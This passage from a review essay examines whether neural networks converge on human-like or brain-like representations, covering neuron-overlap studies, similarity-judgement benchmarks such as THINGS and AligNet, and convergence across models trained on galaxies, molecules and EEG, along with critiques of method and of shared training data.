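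Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar division inside models. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, they estimated

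importance ≈ (change in the neuron's activity between the two problems) × (effect of that activity on the model's preference for the right answer)

They then compared the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When they grouped the tasks by overlap alone, they largely recovered the four domains.

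To check that these neurons mattered, Han and colleagues replaced their activity during one problem with their activity during the paired problem. This lowered accuracy much more on other tasks in the same domain than on tasks in other domains.

| Neurons altered | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
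| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

These results favour the second reading. Large models seem to develop distinct mechanisms for abilities that people also handle separately, but the separation is far from complete. Even tasks in different domains share roughly thirty times as many important neurons as chance would predict, since two random sets of 0.1% of the neurons would overlap by at most about 0.1%.

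Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could make them rely on the same neurons. Han and colleagues found that the overlap in neurons was still informative after they controlled for similar meanings. They also tested GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, and found only a division between language and everything else. They take this as evidence that the finer divisions depend on being able to reason. But GPT-2 could not do the reasoning tasks, and when a model fails a task, the neurons identified as important for it may mostly reflect noise. They also tested no models between GPT-2 and 24 billion parameters, so we can't tell whether the separation grows gradually with capability.

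More importantly, the study includes no brain recordings. Han and colleagues used earlier research to assign tasks to human brain networks, and they note that many of the tasks have not been tested in a scanner. Two systems can divide their work the same way and still represent a given problem differently. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the representations match. It compares brain systems with versions of a language model specialised, through prompts or further training, in six areas such as numbers, space and social reasoning. As the title states, the specialised versions matched the corresponding systems better.

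### The order of processing

A brain and a language model could also build up their representations in a similar order. For each of nine model layers, Raugel and colleagues found how long after the start of a word brain activity best matched that layer. They then correlated those times with the layers' depth. A score of 1 means a perfect correlation, with deeper layers always matching later brain activity.

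Averaged over nine models, the score was 0.99. The smallest model in the Pythia family scored 0.44, which was not distinguishable from chance, and the largest, with 12 billion parameters, scored 0.96. Scores levelled off among the largest Pythia models. For Llama 3.2 3B, the score rose from 0.19 without preceding words to 0.93 with 1,000 words of context, though most of the gain came within the first 50 words.

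A score near 1 means only that the layers' peak times follow a regular order with depth. The peaks could all fall within a small fraction of a second. In Hong and colleagues' electrode recordings, areas that process speech early matched the smallest model best in its early layers, and areas that process it later matched best in its deeper layers. But in the 20-billion-parameter model, most electrodes matched best in the first quarter of the layers, and the correspondence between processing order and layer depth appeared only in the first half of the network. The deeper layers of large models may compute things that have no clear counterpart in these recordings.

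*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of an orderly progression across layers. The study used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. Vectors from BERT, an older language model, predicted activity in many of the same brain areas in all three languages. But most pairs of layers differed little in how well they predicted activity in most areas, even though the layers' representations grew less similar the further apart they were. BERT's vectors, which take the surrounding sentence into account, also did not consistently outperform fixed word vectors that ignore context.

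The conflict with Raugel and colleagues comes partly from differences in method. Yang and colleagues took one scan every two seconds, too slow to follow the processing of a single word, and gave BERT only one sentence at a time. BERT also uses the words that come after the current one, and Raugel and colleagues had found much lower temporal scores for models of this kind. When Yang and colleagues tried Mistral 7B, which uses only preceding words, the layers differed more, but they still did not follow a simple progression from lower to higher brain areas.

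The result for fixed word vectors could help explain why predictions of brain activity soon stop improving as models get larger. If much of what an encoding model picks up is the ordinary meaning of individual words, even small models capture most of it.

### Models trained to be unlike the brain

Most of this evidence is correlational, so Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tried to remove the resemblance and see what else changed. They further trained three small models (BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B) to keep predicting words well while producing vectors from which a linear readout could not predict a person's fMRI scans. For comparison, they trained other copies in the same way but shuffled the scans, so that there was no real brain information to remove.

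The researchers then tested the models on more than 200 linguistic datasets. Overall, models trained to match the scans less closely performed worse than the comparison models. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama but not for GPT-2, where the training reduced the match to the brain by less. Models trained to match the scans more closely did better than the comparison models, though not always better than the originals.

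Merlin and Toneva conclude that similarity to the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. A simpler explanation is that brain activity reflects a text's meaning and grammar, so making a model's vectors useless for predicting brain activity also removes information about both. Shuffled scans do not control for this, because removing their influence takes away nothing useful. A better control would remove an equal amount of information unrelated to the brain.

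Oota and colleagues found that a model's linguistic skills can decline while its match to the brain survives, so the reverse does not hold. They compressed models by storing each parameter less precisely or by setting the smallest parameters to zero. Compression lowered the models' scores on tests of syntax, word forms and the structure of longer passages, but most methods left brain prediction largely unchanged. The two experiments are compatible if the information that predicts the brain is only part of what linguistic tasks require. The compression result is harder to reconcile with AlKhamissi and colleagues' view that knowledge of grammar drives the match, since damage to a model's grammar should then make it worse at predicting the language network.

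## Comparisons with human judgements of similarity and category

A network can predict brain activity by capturing features of it that never affect what a person thinks or does. Similarity judgements test more directly whether a network shares human concepts, because these are by definition groupings and dimensions that show in people's judgements.

### From millions of choices to dozens of dimensions

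The 1,854 objects in THINGS can form about a billion different sets of three, so the project's 4.7 million odd-one-out choices cover less than 0.5% of them. To fill in the rest, researchers give each object a list of numbers, one for each of several unknown properties. The similarity s of two objects is again the sum of the products of their numbers. The model then gives the probability that a person pairs objects a and b and leaves out c:

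P(a with b) = exp(s_ab) / (exp(s_ab) + exp(s_ac) + exp(s_bc))

Here is an invented example with two properties.

| Object | Animal | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Plant | 0 | 1.5 |
| Dog | 1.5 | 0 |

The similarities are 2.25 for the lizard and the dog, 0.75 for the lizard and the plant, and 0 for the plant and the dog. The formula predicts that people will leave out the plant 75% of the time, the dog 17% and the lizard 8%.

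The numbers start out random, and an algorithm adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It allows no negative numbers, so one property cannot cancel another. It also penalises large numbers to push most of them to zero, since most objects have only a few notable properties. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that if researchers allow for too many properties, the penalty shrinks the surplus ones to zero. Researchers then name each remaining property by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

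Predictions of people's choices can reach at most about 67% accuracy, a ceiling estimated from 1,000 sets, each judged by 25 people. Dimensions recovered in this way reach about 64%, so they capture nearly everything predictable about the choices. However, they cover only the objects in the collection, whereas a neural network can process any picture.

### Larger image models are not closer to people

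*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) tested a wide range of image models on the THINGS choices. It counted how often the odd one out according to a network's vectors was also the one the person chose.

A network's accuracy on ImageNet was barely correlated with its agreement with people (0.10). Networks with different architectures but the same training objective agreed with people about equally often, although their ImageNet accuracies varied widely. Agreement differed substantially between networks that shared an architecture but had different objectives. The number of parameters made no difference. The results were the same on two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

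Training data mattered more. Models trained on captioned pictures, or on collections much larger and more varied than ImageNet, generally matched people better. The advantage was clearest after the researchers fitted a linear transformation of each network's vectors to some of the human choices and tested it on other pictures. But all of these models then scored between 60% and 61.5%, even though the captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues therefore doubted that more data of the same kind would close the gap.

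A later comparison suggests that larger models can agree less with human judgements. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained three sizes of vision transformer on ImageNet. The smallest agreed with the THINGS choices 39.3% of the time, and the larger two 34.9% and 34.8%, barely better than guessing. The comparison covers only one family of networks, and 1.4 million pictures may be too few for the larger ones.

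### Broad categories and fine distinctions

The same group then asked at which level of detail networks and people disagree. They collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people for three kinds of three-picture set: all from different categories, all from one category, and two from one category with a third from another. The table shows how often several models agreed with the majority of people who judged each set.

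| | Three categories | One category | Two from one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, an ImageNet classifier | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.0% | 58.8% | 89.2% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
| ViT-B after human-like training | 67.7% | 60.0% | 94.0% |
| Agreement among people | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

The classifier separates categories about as well as people do, but it performs close to chance on how whole categories relate to each other. This fits its training to name objects, which rewards separating lizards from both dogs and plants, but not placing lizards closer to dogs than to plants. The only sign in this table that more capable models of one kind come closer to people is from the two Gemini models, which answered in words, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

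The "human-like training" in the table is a method called AligNet, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2025. It has three steps:

1. Take SigLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with captions, and fit a linear transformation of its vectors to the THINGS choices. This raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%.
2. Group ImageNet pictures by their transformed vectors, and draw ten million sets of three, each with two pictures from one group and one from another.
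3. Use the transformed SigLIP's answers in place of human judgements, and train other networks to reproduce them.

Every network improved on the broad relations between categories, and the larger transformers no longer did worse than the smallest. Networks with this training can score higher than the level of agreement between people, because a majority's answer is easier to predict than an individual's. The networks also became less certain about the sets that took people longer to judge. For sets from three categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5, although the training used no response times.

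Part of the improvement does not depend on human judgements. ViT-B reached 56.2% on the broad relations when it was trained to copy SigLIP's original similarities, without the transformation, and this accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total gain. DINOv2, however, got worse when it copied the original similarities (49.4%) and better when it copied the transformed ones (68.6%).

AligNet also made the networks' representations much more similar to each other. The representations converged because the networks all learned from the same approximation of human judgement, not because the networks got larger. Ordinary training had left the representations different from each other and less human-like.

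### Does resembling people help a model learn?

If human concepts are the best way to organise the world, models with more human-like concepts should also learn better. Consistent with this, networks did better after AligNet training in 32 of 40 tests of learning each category from a single labelled picture.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found a U-shaped relationship between similarity to people and few-shot learning across 491 vision models, as their mathematical analysis had predicted. The models most and least similar to people both learned well from a few examples, and those in between did worse. They conclude that similarity to people is often sufficient for learning efficiently but not necessary. A model's success at few-shot tasks is therefore poor evidence that it has human concepts.

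### Dimensions that look the same and are not

A single agreement score does not show which concepts networks and people share. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) treated a network like a participant in the THINGS experiment. They generated 20 million odd-one-out choices from VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier, and recovered dimensions from those choices with the method used for people. The method gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

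Overall, the two tables of similarities correlated at 0.55. Many of the network's dimensions had obvious names, such as "food-related" or "round", and a few correlated with a human dimension at up to 0.80. But raters who did not know which dimensions came from people judged most human dimensions to be about meaning, while the network's were more often about appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same bias toward appearance. It was smaller in CLIP, which had learned from captions.

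Even the well-matched dimensions differed in what they covered. The human "animal" dimension was consistently high for animals, but its closest counterpart in VGG-16 was very low for some animals and high for some cages and wire mesh, perhaps because photographs of animals often include them. Standard ways of inspecting the network had not revealed this. When Mahner and colleagues generated pictures that scored as high as possible on a dimension, the results seemed to fit its name. They found the mismatch only by looking for pictures on which the human and network scores disagreed.

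That is a reason for caution about newer, more striking results. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from models and recovered 66 dimensions, most of them easy to interpret. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which handles only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts pictures. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' object concepts are not identical to human ones but share key aspects with them.

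Interpretable dimensions are weak evidence that a model's concepts resemble human ones, since VGG-16's dimensions were often interpretable too, and the method favours dimensions that are easy to name. Agreement with human choices is better evidence. Xinhua (2025) reports that multimodal models agreed with those choices more than text-only models did.

### Language models on the same test

Among the 77 open language models that Studdiford and colleagues tested, larger ones matched people's similarity judgements better (a correlation of 0.45). The effect of size disappeared when the researchers accounted for other properties, including the length of the models' vectors. However, lengthening the vectors is one of the main ways to make a model larger, so part of the effect attributed to vector length may be an effect of size.

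Fine-tuning to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of how well a model matched human judgements. Part of this effect may be due to test-taking skill, because a model without such training may not answer in the required form. In the few model families with published versions from each stage of fine-tuning, learning from example answers and from preferences between answers improved the match. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which developers use to make models better at mathematics and coding, had less effect.

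Models that scored higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, tended to match people more closely, with a correlation of 0.74. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 90.9 on that benchmark, matched people less well than some open models with much lower scores. The much smaller and older fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, did notably well. These results are consistent with agreement that rises with capability and then levels off or falls, but one frontier model, since superseded, is not enough evidence to tell which.

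In Studdiford and colleagues' study, multimodal training did not improve the match with human judgements, and after statistical controls it predicted a slightly worse match. This seems to contradict the result for Du and colleagues' models, but the study included few multimodal models and gave them only the names of objects. A model trained on pictures may need a picture as input to use what it learned from them.

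A single task may also overstate how stable a model's concepts are. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared people and language models on two tasks using the same 30 items, listing their features and choosing which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. People's answers to the two tasks implied similar arrangements of the items, while the models' answers agreed less well across tasks. Those models are now old. Repeating the test on current models would be an easy way to check whether their human-like answers reflect one underlying structure.

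Models can also agree with people on individual answers but disagree on how items relate. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of sentences, including sarcasm and young adults' slang. GPT-4's ratings correlated well with people's. But when RSA was used to compare the patterns of similarity between sentences, models agreed with people clearly less than people agreed with each other.

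### Compression and meaning

Categories save effort by discarding detail. Calling both a robin and a penguin "a bird" is shorter than describing each, but it loses the fact that only the robin flies. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) used information theory to score this trade-off, comparing groupings of language models' word vectors with categories from classic psychology experiments.

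The models' groupings matched the broad human categories well above chance. They were worse at reflecting differences within a category, such as people considering a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The models were also more efficient than people by the information-theoretic score. Shani and colleagues suggest that people keep apparently wasteful detail because they need concepts for many purposes, including reasoning and communication.

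If that is right, training for efficient prediction could push models first towards human categories and then past them. But the comparison doesn't show that this happens as models scale. Also, a human category that scores as inefficient may be efficient for a purpose the score doesn't measure.

The weakness at fine detail is the reverse of what Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found for image classifiers, which did worst on the broadest relations. The difference probably comes from the models' training data. People often write that robins and penguins are birds, whereas a photograph shows what a robin looks like but not what it has in common with a penguin.

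### Colour and other senses

Colour is a hard test for a model trained only on text, because the relations between colours seem to depend on experience. People judge purple to be close to both red and blue, so their similarity judgements arrange hues in a circle, although wavelengths of light form a line.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli from six sets of experiments on the senses. The models' ratings correlated significantly with people's in every set. They reproduced the colour circle and the spiral that describes musical pitch, in which notes an octave apart are close together.

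The models could have learned this from ordinary uses of colour words or from explanations of the colour wheel, which are common in books and online. Marjieh and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. Either source would count towards that bound, but only learning from ordinary usage would suggest that the models had arrived at the structure independently. Other researchers have recovered colour coordinates from language models' internal vectors for colour words, as *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* recounts, so the structure is in the models' internal representations as well as their answers.

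Colour may be an unusually favourable case for convergence. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's. The models came close to people on features such as emotion, but were worse on sensory and movement features. In an earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-4 matched people better than GPT-3.5 did, and the researchers linked its gains to its additional training on images. The gains extended to touch, perhaps because images show what surfaces are like. For sensory and movement concepts, a new kind of data may therefore bring models closer to people than more text of the same kind would.

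### The same answer from different evidence

Two systems can give the same answer while relying on different parts of a picture. To find out which parts people consider important, Linsley and colleagues built ClickMe, an online game in which players teach a computer to recognise objects by highlighting the most informative regions of a photograph. For each network, the researchers mapped how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the network's decision, then correlated this map with a map of the regions that players highlighted.

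The match between network and human maps rose with accuracy up to a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, whose maps captured about half of the variation in the human ones. The match fell sharply among more accurate networks, which relied more on backgrounds and other features that people did not mark. The same group reports a similar decline in the match between networks and neurons in the monkey visual system.

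Both the human and the network maps may be partly misleading. Players marked what they thought would help a computer, which may not be what their own visual systems use. Adversarial training tends to make a network's pixel maps smoother, which may account for some of the best-matching network's lead. The fall among ordinary networks is harder to explain away, although pixel maps may also describe some architectures less faithfully than others.

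Linsley and colleagues also used the human maps to train networks to rely on the regions that people had marked. These networks made decisions and reacted to adversarial changes in a more human-like way. As with AligNet, training could reduce the difference between networks and people.

Evidence from mistakes, however, suggests convergence. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues note that early ImageNet classifiers made very different errors from people, but that networks trained on larger collections make more similar ones. Linsley and colleagues also acknowledge that networks' error patterns have become more human-like. The two trends can coexist because a person and a network can make the same mistake for different reasons. Both may misjudge a photograph of a half-hidden dog, the person because the head is out of view and the network because the background is unusual.

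Athreya and Malladi's test with silhouettes showed that higher accuracy still does not guarantee human-like errors. Only a few models in the test were more accurate than people and also made human-like errors. These were commercial systems, so it is hard to tell whether their size, their data or some other part of their training made the difference.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

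Many comparisons first fit a transformation that brings a model's vectors closer to people's choices. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether this can still identify the model that most resembles people. With real people nobody knows the right answer, so they created a situation in which they did:

1. Fit a linear transformation of each of 20 image models to about 4.5 million THINGS choices.
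2. Pick one of the fitted models and have it generate artificial choices, with as much randomness as people show.
3. Go back to the 20 original models, fit each one to the artificial choices, and see which best predicts choices about new pictures.

The procedure should identify the model that generated the choices. It did so less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million artificial choices, and less than half the time with 100,000, which would be a large experiment by most standards. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the procedure is informative, but it often selects the wrong model.

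The errors were also systematic. One version of CLIP repeatedly fit the choices best when another model had generated them. Models whose spaces needed the most reshaping to fit human judgements were the hardest to identify, because other models, once reshaped, could match their choices better than the original model could when its reshaping was refitted from scratch. Limiting every model to 500 dimensions did not help. Identifying only the type of training objective was not much easier, and succeeded 73.7% of the time in a larger set of models.

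This happens because the fit is flexible. A full linear transformation of vectors with 768 numbers has 768², or about 590,000, adjustable values. Avitan and Golan found that restricting the transformation made the right model easier to identify but made all the models worse at predicting human judgements.

The scores of 60% to 61.5% for models trained on captions and very large collections came from flexible fitting, so they cannot show which of those models best matches human judgements. The advantage of these models as a group is also less certain because it was clearest after fitting. The finding that size and architecture matter little is safer because it appeared with and without the transformation, although flexible fitting could hide real differences.

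AligNet's results support the claim that networks can learn a human-like arrangement, but they do not show that the original SigLIP had one, since the transformation supplied much of it. This is less of a problem for Studdiford and colleagues, who built each model's space from its own answers and allowed only shifts, rotations and overall scaling when comparing it with the human one.

Real comparisons are harder than the simulation in that none of the candidate models is the system that produced the human choices. Avitan and Golan recommend testing models on pictures chosen to make their predictions differ. If two models both predict that people will pick the plant as the odd one out from the lizard, the plant and the dog, another million sets like that one won't help distinguish them.

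## Whether shared training data explains the agreement

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from photographs people took or text people wrote. Photographers choose a subject and put it in the middle, and writers mention what other people care about. A network could therefore match human judgements by learning how people depict the world, whether or not those depictions follow any deeper pattern. Two networks could match each other for the same reason, or because they have similar architectures. Researchers may add to the agreement by keeping only designs that do well on tests with human labels.

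Plots of agreement against scale cannot separate this explanation from convergence on the world, because the amount of shared data also grows with scale. If two developers each train a model on a random 1% of the web, about 1% of the first model's documents will also be in the second's training data. If each uses 80% of the web, the overlap is 80%. Real training sets overlap more than random samples of the same size would, because developers favour the same sources. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Llama and PaLM all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and on Wikipedia and books.

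### Changing the overlap on purpose

Li and colleagues trained pairs of small networks with the same architecture and varied the share of training examples each pair had in common, from none to all. They used image classifiers, networks that compress and rebuild pictures, and small language models. CKA rose with the overlap in nearly every case, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of test data. The scores were not calibrated, but the networks' width stayed the same, so the inflation that width can cause doesn't explain the trend.

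They also varied the task while keeping the pictures the same. Each picture combined a shape, a digit and a colour. In some pairs of networks, one learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In other pairs, each network learned two properties, one of them shared, or both learned all three. CKA rose with the number of shared properties. But the tasks also became more demanding, from 8 or 10 categories to 800, and Huh and colleagues' multitask hypothesis predicts that more demanding tasks increase agreement anyway. Comparing two networks that both learn only the shape would show how much sharing a task matters by itself.

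*Convergence Without Understanding* cites these experiments as evidence that overlapping data and tasks cause convergence. That is a fair reading for small networks. But even when two networks had no training examples in common, their examples came from the same collection, so the experiments varied whether networks shared examples, not whether they shared a source. Bansal and colleagues had already joined networks trained on separate halves of a collection, with little loss of accuracy. Training on identical examples therefore increases agreement but isn't necessary for it.

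A theoretical result suggests that data and training objective may produce different kinds of agreement. Shi and colleagues studied a simple mathematical model of two learners with different contrastive objectives. With enough data, the learners agreed on the order of the distances between items but not on the distances themselves. The result is only tentative evidence about real models, because tests on trained networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of its predictions.

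For large language models, the evidence is more indirect. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that concepts on the same topic clustered reliably in three of four models, but true synonyms did so in only one. "Doctor" and "hospital" often appear in the same passage, whereas a writer who uses "doctor" may never need "physician". The paper attributes the result more to shared statistics of the training text than to convergence regardless of architecture, but leaves the question open. However, Huh and colleagues' derivation starts from co-occurrence, so evidence that models learn which things occur together does not count against their argument. The dispute is about whether those co-occurrences come from the world or from habits of writing.

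### Photographs, satellite images and cells

Image networks trained on web photographs predict the activity of neurons in monkeys, which don't learn to see from those photographs. Shared training examples therefore cannot explain the match. The photographs could still contribute to it, since people photograph things at the scale and from the angles at which primates usually see them.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues tested this in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) by training versions of DINOv3, which learns from pictures without labels. Three versions had the same architecture, number of parameters (300 million) and number of training images (10 million), but one learned from ordinary photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. They then fitted encoding models to fMRI scans of eight people and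 MEG recordings of four people looking at everyday scenes and objects.

Training on any of the three kinds of image improved the match to the brain. A network can therefore become more brain-like without training on ordinary photographs, presumably because edges and textures have much in common at every scale. Training on ordinary photographs gave the best match in most brain regions, including V1. However, the test pictures were also ordinary photographs, which were new to the networks trained on satellite and cell images, so this result is weaker evidence for the importance of human-like experience than it seems. Scanning people while they look at satellite images would help separate the effect of human-like experience from the effect of testing a network on the kind of image it was trained on.

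In another comparison, four networks trained on 1.7 billion photographs differed only in size. Increasing the size from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the average correlation with the fMRI scans from 0.096 to 0.107, with each step adding less than the one before. The gain was clearest in regions far from V1, such as parts of the prefrontal cortex. The network also needed the most training to match those regions. The scores were not calibrated against shuffled pictures, and larger networks have longer vectors, so some of this small gain may come from having more predictors.

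### Adding human likeness from outside

Ordinary training doesn't seem to give networks everything they need to resemble people, since adding human data can help. Gokce and colleagues fitted a readout from a network to brain recordings, froze it, and then adjusted the network to reduce the prediction errors, alternating with ordinary ImageNet training. The match to the brain improved moderately and kept improving as they added recordings, whereas the benefit of more ordinary training had levelled off. The gains carried over to other datasets and recording methods, so the networks hadn't just learned the quirks of one scanner. The exception was a noisy set of EEG recordings, which made the match slightly worse.

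Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the image regions that people had marked as important. This method, called *harmonisation*, improved the networks' match to both human behaviour and the activity of monkey neurons. The researchers conclude that further improvements "will not come for free from internet data".

Both interventions show that human data can supply something ordinary training leaves out, but they leave open whether other data could supply it too. Linsley and colleagues themselves propose training networks on experience more like an animal's. If that worked, a network could become more human-like without receiving any human answers.

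### Galaxies

Astronomy is a useful test because no human decides how a galaxy looks. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) compared eleven families of models, with roughly 10 million to 28 billion parameters. The models received images of the same galaxies from two ground-based telescope surveys and from the James Webb Space Telescope, which records infrared light. For some galaxies, the data also included a *spectrum*, a list of the galaxy's brightness at each wavelength. Only two families had been trained mainly on astronomical data.

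Calibrated mutual kNN was higher for larger models in 60 of 96 comparisons, where chance would give 48. Calibrated CKA showed no trend. The 96 comparisons reuse the same models and aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.02 suggests. DINOv3 went against the trend, with agreement rising in only 9 of 27 comparisons. Its smaller versions were trained to copy one very large version. The larger copies were more like that version but less like other models.

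Agreement between models depended more on how well physical properties could be recovered from their representations than on their size. Borrell and colleagues measured how well a linear readout could recover each galaxy's stellar mass, its rate of star formation relative to that mass, and its redshift, which indicates distance. Models with better readouts represented galaxy images more like Specformer, a model trained on spectra, represented the same galaxies' spectra. This remained true after the researchers controlled for the number of parameters. Shared examples and captions can hardly explain the agreement, since a spectrum and a photograph have almost nothing in common as signals. This is the best evidence here for convergence on something outside human culture.

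*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) followed this up by comparing every layer of 36 models. All 139 comparisons showed more agreement on neighbours than expected by chance, even after calibration for the search across layers. Most of that agreement remained when the researchers statistically removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, so the most obvious properties don't fully explain it. But larger models did not agree more once the analysis accounted for vector length, architecture and survey.

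Most of these comparisons also used a single network on two images of the same galaxy from different telescopes. They show that the network's representation stays similar when the telescope changes, which is a weaker result than agreement between separately trained networks.

The paper's title refers to a further test. A readout fitted to predict redshift from one telescope's images explained about half of the variation in redshift in new images from that telescope. On images from the other telescope, it did worse than guessing the average, for every model tested. Neighbours can still match when a readout fails to transfer. For example, if galaxies are arranged by distance along a line that points north in one space and east in the other, each galaxy has the same neighbours in both, but a readout that measures position along the north–south axis is useless in the second space. Both spaces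 contain the information about redshift, but in different directions.

### Molecules and materials

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the 3D positions of atoms as input, and others take a molecule written as a string of characters. The main measure of similarity was a version of CKA that counts only near neighbours, and it was not calibrated for chance. Distance correlation, which compares the whole space, gave similar results.

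Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately were more similar to the most accurate one, UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as convergence on a common representation of physical reality, but shared training data is a serious alternative explanation. They tested the models on structures from OMat24, a collection that had been part of the training data for UMA Medium and many of the other models. Training on OMat24 would make a model both more accurate on the test and more similar to UMA Medium, even if nothing else about it improved.

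Their other results support this alternative. On OMat24, two models with different architectures but the same training data had more similar representations than two models with the same architecture but different training data. On large molecules unlike anything in most models' training data, models instead grouped by architecture. Nearly all the models performed badly on these molecules but represented them in much the same way, so models can agree because they lack the same information.

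The match between string models and atom-position models is harder to attribute to shared data, because they mostly trained on different datasets. But for small molecules, a string listing atoms and bonds contains most of the information in the atoms' positions, so agreement is easier to reach.

*Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) finds less support for convergence in four models that predict forces between atoms. Each model encoded chemical elements and structures in its own way, and linear maps from one model's features to another's left significant errors. Four models are too few to show a trend with size. The test is also stricter than the one Edamadaka and colleagues use, since two models can agree on which materials are neighbours even when neither contains everything needed to reconstruct the other's features.

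### Brain signals and simulated worlds

Some networks now train directly on EEG signals. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) compared 14 such models from five families, using recordings of six people watching a television series. To estimate how much agreement would arise by chance, they slid one signal along the other in time, which breaks the pairing but preserves the smoothness of EEG. Ordinary shuffling would destroy that smoothness and set the chance level too low.

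After this calibration, both mutual kNN and CKA between families were higher for models whose vectors better predicted standard properties of the signal, such as its power in different frequency bands. Parameter count did not consistently matter. The first result is partly true by construction, because two models' vectors will tend to be more alike if they contain the same few properties more clearly. Without calibration, one family would have seemed to converge with the image model DINOv2 as it scaled, because their raw agreement rose with size. But agreement with the time-shifted signal rose about as fast.

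A *world model* predicts how an environment will change after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors for five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope. Each predictor received its images through one of seven frozen image networks, so they started from different descriptions of the same scenes. The researchers used mutual kNN to compare each predictor with a reference predictor built on the smallest DINOv2.

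Over ten rounds of training, predictors built on two other vision transformers became more like the reference in most environments. After the first round, their agreement was usually lower than that between the frozen image networks, so they did not simply inherit the later agreement from those networks. The predictor built on a convolutional ResNet stayed different. The researchers attribute this to architecture, but the ResNet version was also the worst at planning in four of the five environments, so it may just have been too weak. The experiment shows that a common prediction task can increase agreement, but it does not test the shared-data explanation because all the predictors had the same design and trained on the same simulations.

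| Study | Measure | Calibrated? | Does agreement rise with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrell and colleagues | Mutual kNN, CKA | Yes | Often for mutual kNN, not for CKA |
| Duraphe and colleagues | Mainly mutual kNN | Yes | No, after controls |
| Edamadaka and colleagues | Neighbour-based CKA, distance correlation | No | Rises with accuracy; size not isolated |
| Waehner and colleagues | Mutual kNN, CKA | Yes, by time shifts | Not consistently |
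| Li, Ma and colleagues | Mutual kNN | Not reported | Predictor size not varied |

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The results rule out the explanation that models agree only because they trained on the same human-made examples, since agreement also appears between models with different training sets and on inputs that no person wrote or photographed. The results do not rule out that similar data sources, architectures and objectives contribute substantially. Evidence that model size itself increases agreement is especially limited outside ordinary pictures and text. Nobody in these studies directly tested whether researchers' selection of human-like designs contributes to the agreement.

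A better experiment would vary size and shared data independently. One set of networks could learn from cameras that take pictures on a timer, and another from laser scanners that measure distances, so that no photographer or writer chooses what to record. Researchers would control the overlap, meaning the share of moments in one network's training data that the other network also receives through its own sensor. They would then test both on new places recorded in both ways, with calibrated scores and layers chosen in advance, and fit

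agreement = a + b log(size) + c × overlap + d × overlap × log(size)

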